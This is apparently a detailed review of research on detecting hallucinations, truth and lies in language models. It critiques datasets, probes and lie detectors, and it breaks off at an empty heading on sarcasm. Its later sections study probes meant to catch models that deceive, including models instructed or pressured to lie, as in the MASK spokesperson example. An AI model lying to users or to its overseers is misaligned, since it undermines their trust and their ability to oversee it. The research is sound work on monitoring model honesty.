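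In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tested a detector on AI agents that use tools, at different lengths and levels of difficulty. If a user says "I want to fly to Sydney" and the agent fills in a departure date the user never gave, the date counts as a hallucination. Their detector, the Latent Critic, is a small set of trained weights that processes the conversation alongside the original model and identifies the invented detail. They compared it with a separate language model they trained on the same examples to judge the text. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-4B's tool calls.

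| Group of tool calls | Latent Critic | Text-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| Second quarter | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| Third quarter | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Longest quarter | 0.955 | 0.903 |
| Longest tenth | 0.865 | 0.803 |
| Tool requires one detail | 0.926 | 0.896 |
| Tool requires two details | 0.971 | 0.880 |
| Tool requires three or more | 0.978 | 0.960 |

The Latent Critic's score barely changed across the four quarters. It was lower in the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 calls and a wide margin of error. The score also stayed between 0.959 and 0.982 across short and long conversations. However, the number of required details and the length of the conversation are only rough indicators of difficulty, because the researchers did not measure how often the model failed at each task.

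The Latent Critic differs from an ordinary probe because its weights alter the hidden states it uses. A linear probe on the original model's hidden states scored only 0.782, and 0.616 on unfamiliar tools. The text-only judge scored 0.915 overall, so much of the evidence was visible in the conversation. The detection target is also lack of support rather than falsity.

### PARALLAX and answers supplied in the prompt

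Dataset construction can have a larger effect than length. *PARALLAX* tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, and ran a few of the methods on 11 more models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains ready-made answers, and the detector uses the hidden states the model computes while processing them. According to the paper, the model writes its own answers in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench.

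The paper tests for clues in the wording with a text-similarity baseline. This baseline computes the cosine similarity between the word counts of the wrong answer and those of the reference answer, giving distinctive words more weight. The table compares this baseline with some of the detectors. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, uses differences between the hidden states in four of the upper layers.

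| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's method | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Variation in hidden states over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM (another trained probe) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
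| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On HaluEval, the baseline scored 0.98 without using the model, and two other probes scored 1.00. When the researchers had Llama write its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The paper concludes that much of the field's reported progress comes from how people built the datasets.

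The paper found two consistent exceptions, DRIFT and Azaria and Mitchell's method, both of which learn from labelled examples. Each reached 0.91 on HaluBench and averaged 0.88 across all 12 models. The paper reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

The detector's score of 0.27 on TruthfulQA probably reflects confident errors. The paper suggests that models repeat popular misconceptions with little variation. Reversing the detector's scores would give 0.73, the same as DRIFT's score.

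### Checking PARALLAX's premises

The baseline's AUROC of 0.98 is hard to interpret because the formula compares a question's wrong answer with its reference answer. Both answers would therefore get the same score, and the AUROC on a balanced set of such pairs would be exactly 0.5. The researchers must have computed the baseline in some other way, perhaps by comparing each answer with the reference. That would use the answer key, which a detector doesn't have. A trained text-only baseline would be a better check for clues in the wording.

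*PARALLAX* also describes an unusual prompt format, in which each prompt contains both the correct and the wrong answer. *aiXamine* (2025), which includes HaluEval in a collection of safety tests, describes the usual format, in which each prompt contains either factual or hallucinated content and the model must classify it. Results from the two-answer format may not apply to studies that used the usual one.

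Whatever the format, HaluEval's wrong answers may differ in style from a model's ordinary mistakes because they were written to be wrong. *HaluEval* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that ChatGPT wrote them on instruction and a filter kept the difficult ones. *The Illusion of Progress* found that they also tend to be longer. DRIFT's fall to 0.62 is the best evidence that style and length affect scores, but that test made two changes at once. It removed the answers from the prompt and used Llama's own errors. Li and colleagues, who built the OpenHalDet benchmark, note that HaluEval and RAGTruth were not designed mainly to compare different kinds of detector.

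Several details suggest that HaluBench's answers were ready-made too. *PARALLAX* lists 250 correct and 250 wrong answers for the whole dataset, but 12 models writing their own answers would each make a different number of errors. It also reports a HaluBench score for the baseline, which needs a wrong answer and a reference to compare. Another probe scored 0.97, and according to the paper that probe works only when the prompt supplies the answer. If the answers were ready-made, the 0.91 measures how well a probe can judge text that the model didn't write. Wording could account for part of that score, since the baseline reached 0.77, not the roughly 0.50 that the paper gives for datasets of this kind.

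Agnimo and colleagues explain that RAGTruth's human labels apply to fixed responses from six older models, so a study that generates new responses can't use those labels. None of the six is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*, so those 12 must either have processed the old responses or written new ones that the labels don't describe. If they wrote new ones, even a perfect detector would score about 0.5.

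### Task type in RAGTruth

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) describes a shortcut in the RAGTruth dataset: a detector can score better than chance by recognizing which task a response comes from. RAGTruth combines question answering, summarization and data-to-text tasks, in which a model turns structured records into prose. In the test set, annotators found unsupported content in 123 of Llama-2-7B's 150 data-to-text responses, compared with 52 of its 150 answers and 51 of its 150 summaries.

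The researchers therefore tried a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 faulty responses and correctly passes 197 of the 224 good ones. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of those two rates:

(123/226 + 197/224) / 2 = 0.71.

Azaria and Mitchell's method scored 0.70 on the same data, and a semantic entropy probe scored 0.71. ReDeEP, which compares how much a response draws on the supplied text and on the model's own knowledge, scored 0.73 to 0.75. Data-to-text prompts are also easy to recognise because they contain structured JSON records. A linear probe identified them from Llama's hidden states with an AUROC of 1.0. Task type is a question-side shortcut, like the subjects that helped predict errors on ParaRel.

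Scores within each task were much lower. The table compares ReDeEP with the researchers' own linear probe.

| Detector | All tasks | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

ReDeEP did worse than chance on data-to-text responses, so most of its overall score must have come from differences between tasks. The linear probe's margin over chance fell by nearly half, but its score stayed above 0.6 on every task.

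### Why Grounding Probes reports better results on RAGTruth

*Grounding Probes* reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on the dataset where the trained probes in *PARALLAX* did no better than chance. In *Grounding Probes*, one language model, the observer, processes a document, a question and another model's response. A linear probe then uses the observer's hidden states to predict whether the response contains unsupported content. The three studies differ in several ways.

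| | PARALLAX | Dubanowska and colleagues | Grounding Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Human annotations | Human annotations | Human annotations |
| Training responses | 400 | Llama-2-7B's only | 15,090, from six models |
| Test responses | 100 | 450 | 2,700 |
| Source of hidden states | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-2-7B | Four observer models |
| AUROC, all tasks | 0.46–0.47 | 0.80 | 0.88–0.89 |
| AUROC, average over tasks | Not reported | 0.66 | 0.86 for the best probe |

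The labels come from the same annotations, so they can't explain the difference unless *PARALLAX* applied them to new responses. Its test set was so small that chance could move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.12 in either direction. DRIFT also had 49,164 features to fit on 400 responses, so it could easily memorise the training data.

*Grounding Probes* also shows how much the score depends on which tokens the probe uses and how it is trained. With 5,000 training responses, averaging the hidden states over the whole response gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80. Using only the second-last token gave 0.63 to 0.70, and using the last token before the response gave 0.52. Even with all 15,090 responses, a probe on the full hidden state fit the training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on the test set. Reducing each hidden state to 512 numbers raised the test score to 0.88 to 0.89, and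 stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked slightly better.

None of this fully explains why the probes in *PARALLAX* did no better than chance. DRIFT also averages over the response, and the paper found that a few hundred examples were enough on other datasets. A mismatch between labels and responses would explain the result more simply, but the paper gives too little detail to confirm it.

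The overall score in *Grounding Probes* also overstates how well the probe detects errors within one kind of response. The best probe's AUROC is 0.894 overall, but it averages 0.859 when computed separately for each of the three tasks and 0.857 when computed separately for each of the six models that wrote the responses. Error rates range from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B, so recognising a weak model's style would raise the overall score. No reported figure holds both the task and the writer fixed, so the AUROC for one writer on one task might be lower than either average.

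Since the observer didn't write the response, its hidden states can't show what the writer represented as true or how confident it was. The probe must be using the observer's own processing of the text, perhaps including the relation between the response and the document. The same four models reported this information poorly when asked whether a response contained unsupported content, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73, although the researchers tried only one prompt.

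### Moving detectors to new datasets

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. ReDeEP scored 0.52, Azaria and Mitchell's method 0.55, and the linear probe 0.51.

The linear probe may transfer better than its reported AUROC indicates. On two of the RAGTruth tasks, its AUROC equals its recall to four decimal places, which suggests that the researchers computed it from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. An AUROC computed this way can be close to 0.5 when the cut-off doesn't suit the new data, even if the probe still ranks responses well. The figures for Azaria and Mitchell's method don't show this pattern, so the evidence that it transfers poorly is stronger.

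*Grounding Probes* found that transfer depended on the task. Without further training, its probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The lower dialogue scores may be due to the lack of dialogue in RAGTruth, but RAGTruth does include summaries, so this doesn't explain the lower summary scores.

The good result on question answering could partly reflect answer length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth's question-answering task, and wrong answers also tend to be longer in HaluEval, so a probe that learned to flag long answers would do well on both. The test that compared responses of similar length covered only RAGTruth. Repeating it on HaluEval would show how much of the transfer remains when answers are of similar length.

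DRIFT transferred poorly between most pairs of datasets. On HaluBench, it scored 0.73 when trained on HaluEval but 0.31 when trained on RAGTruth, so in the second case it mostly ranked wrong answers as safer than correct ones. But in the same set of results, DRIFT scored only 0.80 when trained and tested on HaluBench, compared with 0.91 in the paper's main results, and *PARALLAX* doesn't explain the difference.

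### What geometric scores respond to

Geometric scores describe the shape of a model's hidden states or attention without using labels. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* tested three of them on Llama-3.1-8B. For a response of m tokens, let H be a table with one row per token, each row being that token's hidden state. Then

Hidden Score = (1/m) × log det(HHᵀ).

The determinant is large when the hidden states are long and point in different directions, and small when some are nearly copies of others. Matrix Entropy measures how evenly the hidden states spread over the available directions. The Attention Score measures how much each token attends to itself.

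The researchers wrote questions and answers in three domains: multiplying whole numbers, giving the year of a historical event and counting how often a word appears in a list. Every answer was a number, so they could create errors by changing it. The table gives AUROCs for the largest errors, at the layer that worked best.

| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
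| Hidden Score | 0.92 (layer 30) | 0.69 (layer 16) | 0.53 (layer 14) | 0.57 (layer 30) |
| Matrix Entropy | 0.92 (layer 30) | 0.56 (layer 16) | 0.53 (layer 30) | 0.56 (layer 30) |
| Attention Score | 0.86 (layer 31) | 0.75 (layer 16) | 0.65 (layer 16) | 0.60 (layer 30) |

No single layer suited every domain. The figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose each layer from 32 using the same data they reported results on. When they combined the domains, performance fell close to chance. Typical mathematics and history answers differed more than correct and wrong answers within a domain did, so the scores mostly separated domains.

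Other faults often affected the scores more than factual errors did. Across all three domains, the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.94 for answers to the wrong question and 0.83 for answers that stopped early. It tended to rate incoherent answers as safe, probably because they repeated one sentence with different numbers, which gave H many similar rows and made the determinant small. Matrix Entropy detected incoherent answers but had an AUROC of only 0.39 for incomplete ones.

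To remove the effect of the domain, the researchers compared each answer with altered versions of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, computed the geometric score for each version, and used

normalised score = (score of the answer − average of the altered versions) / spread of the altered versions.

On the smallest errors, with all domains combined, this raised the Hidden Score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 and the Attention Score's from 0.55 to 0.89. As in a within-question comparison, only the answer changes. The hidden states therefore contained information about which number was right, but differences between domains had masked it.

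Altered versions are harder to produce when the answer is a name or a paragraph. Because the researchers supplied every answer, including the wrong ones, the method may also measure whether an answer matches the model's prediction instead of whether it is true. If the question is 46 × 53, a model that can multiply will predict 2438, and any other number will differ from that prediction. A model that had miscalculated would probably predict its own wrong number, but this experiment did not test that case.

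## Do probes trained on true and false statements find truth or plausibility?

Probes can find more than plausibility, but only if their training data separates plausibility from truth and the model has learned the facts. The earliest probes failed when researchers added "not" to the statements. Later probes work on negated statements in more capable models, but they do little better than chance on statements that the model gets wrong about half the time.

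In these experiments, researchers write the statements instead of collecting a model's answers. The model processes "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and the probe learns to separate the two hidden states. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, so detecting that Paris is an easy subject doesn't help the probe. The countries must be balanced too. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, because otherwise statements ending in "China" would mostly have been true.

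This design controls for question difficulty but not for plausibility. After "Paris is in", a language model gives "France" a much higher probability than "Japan", so a probe could separate the true statement from the false one by detecting how probable the last word is.

### Azaria and Mitchell's experiment

Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they took true statements from tables and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts.

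At the best layer, the classifier's accuracy averaged 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. For Llama 2 7B, it ranged from 69% on statements about chemical elements to 92% on statements about cities. The same kind of classifier scored only 54% on the outputs of BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true.

Azaria and Mitchell argued that their probe measured more than a sentence's probability. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62. But the sentences differ in length and vocabulary, which strongly affect a sentence's total probability. The probe could still be detecting how well the parts of a sentence fit together.

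The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT generated. Its accuracy ranged from 56% to 64%, depending on the layer, and it classified about 70% of the sentences as true when only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that it might be classifying any plausible sentence as true. A higher cut-off raised the best accuracy to 71%. In later tests, the method's results also varied widely between datasets.

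### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got similar results. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Across three layers, accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% on the original statements to 37–41% on the negated ones. On statements about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

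A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same score, so an accuracy of 82% on the original statements would become 18% on the negated ones. The actual figures lie between 18% and 50%, so negation did change the probes' scores, but usually not enough to reverse their classifications.

More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original topics, including the affirmative versions of the test statements, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts was still only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

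They list several candidates, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe that detected any of these would have scored well on the original data. Researchers can rule out the first by adding negated statements. The others are harder to rule out, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are widely believed and easy to look up.

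Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 and that needs no truth labels. It takes pairs of a statement x and its negation, and trains a probe to minimise

(1 − p(x) − p(not x))² + min(p(x), p(not x))².

The first term is smallest when the two scores add to 1, and the second is smallest when one of them is 0. A probe could make both terms zero by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it, but its accuracy would be about 50%. The method found almost exactly this solution. In one layer, the average score was 0.99 for affirmative sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, and accuracy was 57%. Burns and colleagues had included a rescaling step to hide the grammatical difference, but it did not work on these sentences.

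### Separating likely text from true text

Marks and Tegmark used negation to separate truth from likelihood. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the statement false. They measured how strongly truth correlated with the log-probability that Llama 2 70B gave each statement.

| Statements | Example | Correlation of truth with log-probability |
|---|---|---|
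| City locations | The city of Baghdad is in China (false) | 0.85 |
| City locations, negated | The city of Paris is not in France (false) | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" (false) | 0.95 |
| Spanish words, negated | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" (true) | −0.89 |

A detector of likely text should therefore tend to score false statements higher than true ones in the negated datasets. To build such a detector, Marks and Tegmark had a model write passages of ordinary text, then ended each passage with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained to tell these endings apart was accurate on the Spanish words but worse than chance where truth and likelihood conflicted.

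Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better, especially in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. Training on both affirmative and negated statements about cities improved accuracy on negated statements about Spanish words. Likelihood alone can't explain that improvement, because it is misleading for those negated statements. But as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, their statements are all simple and uncontroversial, so the probes might still be detecting what people commonly believe.

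They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They showed Llama 2 a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and measured

D = P("TRUE") − P("FALSE").

They then pushed the hidden states of false statements along a probe's direction and computed

effect = (D after the push − D before) / (D for true statements − D for false ones).

An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The table gives the effects for probes that use the difference between two averages. It also includes results from the reverse experiment on true statements.

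| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Most of the truth directions had large effects, but so did the direction for likely text, which came from passages unrelated to truth. The test statements were affirmative sentences about Spanish words, for which truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95, so making a statement register as more likely might also have made the model label it "TRUE". Repeating the experiment on negated statements would separate the effect of truth from that of likelihood. For now, the causal evidence against the plausibility explanation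 is weaker than the evidence from classification.

### Truth and grammatical polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the negation failure by finding two directions where earlier researchers had looked for one. A simplified version of their account is

hidden state = average + truth × g + (truth × polarity) × s.

Truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Polarity is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while s tracks truth × polarity and so reverses when the statement is negated. Truth and truth × polarity are equal in affirmative statements, so training a probe on those alone doesn't distinguish g from s, and the probe will use both.

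Suppose such a probe gives s twice as much weight as g. Its score is then truth + 2 × (truth × polarity).

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Paris is in France: 1 + 2 = 3 | Paris is in Japan: −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Negated | Paris is not in Japan: 1 − 2 = −1 | Paris is not in France: −1 + 2 = 1 |

With a cut-off of 0, the probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones wrongly. If g and s had equal weight, both negated statements would score 0, and if g had more weight than s, the probe would classify all four statements correctly. Under this account, accuracy on negated statements can therefore be below, at or above chance, depending on how strongly a model represents each component.

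In this example, truth × polarity is +1 whenever the named city is in the named country, as in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". This fits what Marks and Tegmark observed in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In early layers, true statements about cities separated from false ones in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements, but in later layers the directions aligned. They suggested that the early layers represent "close association" and the later ones something closer to truth.

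Training a difference-of-averages probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes s from the probe, because s cancels out in both the average of the true statements and the average of the false ones. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements for a classifier that accounts for polarity.

### More capable models

These early results came from older models, and negation causes less trouble in some later ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, across eight Llama models and six topics. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success.

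| Models | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute Levinstein and Herrmann's result to the model rather than the probe. They also argue that correcting for polarity matters less as models improve, because the direction learned from affirmative statements moves closer to the general one. The trend is clear, but their standard for success is low, since an AUROC of 0.55 would count.

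They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on statements joined by "and" or "or", and every probe did better than chance. This is a weaker test of logic than negation, because only negation makes a plausible pairing of city and country count against the statement. A detector that added up how true each half seemed would rank every true statement above every false one with the same connective. True "and" statements have two true halves, while false ones have one or none. True "or" statements have at least one true half, while false ones have none.

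Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to question answering. One test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and paired each question with one correct and one wrong answer, so question difficulty can't explain the transfer. The probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself.

On TriviaQA, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The test pooled answers to different questions, so some of the probe's success could come from detecting question difficulty.

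Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and found that small changes to a sentence weaken the signal that separates true statements from false ones. They added typos, used Yoda's word order, or translated the statements into French or Spanish, then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROCs on Azaria and Mitchell's statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less like the model's training data. Translation weakened the signal more than its small effect on the text's probability would suggest. Negation had no effect on a neural-network probe trained on negated statements, so the information was still available, though a probe trained only on affirmative statements might miss it.

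In this study, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost accuracy fastest, which makes it less clear that more capable models have a more stable truth signal. The comparison is uncertain because it is unclear how the decline was measured. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised but report values such as −1.53, and a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't fall below −1. Garbled text may also stop a model from recognising which fact a statement is about, and we would then expect a weaker truth signal.

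### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own errors

Many of the false statements in the original dataset are absurd, such as one about flying zebras. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results closely, then replaced these statements with plausible ones. They judged plausibility by perplexity, which is low for probable text. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% of possible versions with the lowest perplexity, then chose a false version with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one. For example, "Tantalum has the symbol Cs" became "Tantalum has the symbol Tm".

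For Llama 2 7B, the original probe's average accuracy at the best layer fell from 83% to 74% across the same five topics. Training on the new statements raised it to 77%. For OPT-6.7b, accuracy fell from 72% to 65%. The false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a detector of likely text should have done badly. The results are therefore good evidence that the probes also used something else, at least in Llama. Accuracy on cities barely changed, while accuracy on animals fell from 79% to 58%, although the new animal dataset had only 116 statements.

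Servedio and colleagues then tested the probes on the models' own errors. They asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times each and kept those it answered correctly about half the time. One resulting pair of true and false statements is "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Even when trained on such statements, the probes had an average accuracy of at most 59% for Llama and 58% for OPT.

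This test controls for difficulty well, because each question has similar numbers of correct and wrong answers. It is also deliberately hard, because it uses questions that the model answers inconsistently, and some labels may be wrong because GPT-4o mini assigned them. Gekhman and colleagues had more success ranking different answers to a single question, but they used newer models and trained their probe on questions that the model could answer. The result shows that a probe's accuracy on a table of simple facts is a poor guide to its accuracy on uncertain cases, but not that probes fail on all of a model's errors.

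### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels must place every statement between true and false, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They counted these as neither true nor false for the model. Their datasets also contain true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, about cities, medicines and word meanings. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

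They gave the two-way probes a way to abstain. Conformal prediction turns a probe's score into a set of possible labels, chosen so that

P(the correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the user accepts. If the set contained both "true" and "false", or neither, they counted the answer as "neither". The two-way probes still often gave invented statements a single confident label. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which holds only for data like the examples used to set the thresholds, and those contained no invented statements.

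Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a three-way probe from three classifiers, one each for true, false and "neither" statements. It examines every token instead of only the last one, because whether a sentence is true may be clear before its last token. The three-way probe classified statements more accurately than the two-way probes and transferred better to new subjects. A simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well when tested on that token, so much of the improvement probably came from adding a third label to the training data.

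The researchers also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth along a single axis. But this finding is partly a result of the probe's design. The "true" classifier must separate true statements from both false and invented ones, and the "false" classifier must separate false statements from both true and invented ones. Their directions would generally not be exact opposites even if a single axis separated true statements from false ones.

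The third label may also reflect unfamiliar names. Brzezinka's probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, and "Staakess" and "Marbate" are both invented. A harder test would use real places whose locations the model has not learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention a statement that puts Bissau in Congo, which is false but might be neither true nor false for a model that never encountered the city. They acknowledge that whether invented names are a good substitute for missing knowledge needs further checking.

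### From simple facts to hard questions

Probes' success on simple facts shows that a model's hidden states can distinguish true statements from false ones when the model has learned the relevant fact. Marks and Tegmark chose simple facts so that a model's ignorance would not affect their results. On hard questions, the model may not have learned the answer, and no probe can recover a fact the model doesn't contain.

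Suppose a model knows the relevant fact for 20% of a set of hard questions, and a probe ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 95% of the time for those questions and 50% of the time for the rest. Its average within-question AUROC would be

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59.

A probe could therefore detect truth and still look almost useless on hard questions. Similarly, 95% accuracy on capital cities is weak evidence of how well the probe will perform when the model has to guess.

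Misconceptions are a different problem because the model has learned something false. A probe that detects what people commonly believe would classify a popular myth as true, and so might one that accurately detects what the model represents as true. Simple facts can't distinguish these probes from one that detects truth, because common belief, the model's knowledge and the truth all agree on those facts. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with such confounds.

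## Do lie detectors respond to lies, to false content or to disobeyed instructions?

Existing lie detectors respond to lies, false content and disobeyed instructions, in proportions that depend on their training data. In one test on Llama 3.3 70B, eight of nine earlier probes tended to rate a correct answer that broke a formatting rule as less honest than a wrong answer that followed it. Probes trained on data that separates truth from obedience do much better. There is still little evidence on whether any lie detector avoids flagging a model's honest mistakes.

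### What a lie detector should ignore

Unlike an error detector, a lie detector must not respond to honest mistakes. It also shouldn't respond to open fiction, such as an actor's lines, although researchers disagree about what counts as fiction. The table compares a lie detector with a detector of false content and a detector of disobedience.

| Case | False-content detector | Lie detector | Disobedience detector |
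|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be accurate, the model answers correctly | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| Told to be accurate, it makes an honest mistake | Warning | No warning | No warning |
| Told to be accurate, it lies | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| Told to lie, it lies | Warning | Warning | No warning |
| Told to lie, it answers correctly | No warning | No warning | Warning |
| Told to read out a false line from a play, it does so | Warning | No warning | No warning |

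Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule as well. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that some probes learn to detect the broken rule rather than the lie. Researchers can identify such a probe by testing it on cases where a model lies because it was instructed to, or tells the truth despite instructions to lie. These cases are rare unless researchers create them.

### Training on instructions

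*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied a common method for training probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers take a simple fact, such as a sentence about the blue whale, and insert it as the model's reply to two instructions. One is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The probe learns to predict which instruction preceded the reply. Researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe uses hidden states from before the sentence becomes true or false.

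Because the reply is the same in both copies, the probe can learn only the effect of the instruction. The training data contain no lies that the model chose to tell.

The method relies on models lying when told to and not otherwise. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" matches "the model lied", when both instructions are equally common:

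agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction].

Suppose a model lies 2% of the time under an honest instruction and 90% of the time under a deceptive one. If the two instructions are used equally often, labeling answers by instruction gives the same result as labeling them by whether the model lied 94% of the time. A probe that detected only the instruction would then look like an excellent lie detector. Jayabahu tested whether probes could tell obedient from disobedient answers when every prompt contained a deceptive instruction. Only two of the five tests had enough examples of each, and their AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

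Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the facts explained 2.5%. The researchers infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But this pattern would also appear if the probes detected the instructions themselves, because the two classes have different instructions but share the same facts.

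They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The default instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The single instruction pair that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types for each dataset gave 0.797, but that choice was made with hindsight. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time, though a random choice would have been right about 6% of the time.

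The default probe's lowest score was 0.374, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. In one example, the prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer, but a probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may classify a true answer as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie, as a disobedience detector would.

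### Sarcasm, recital and translation

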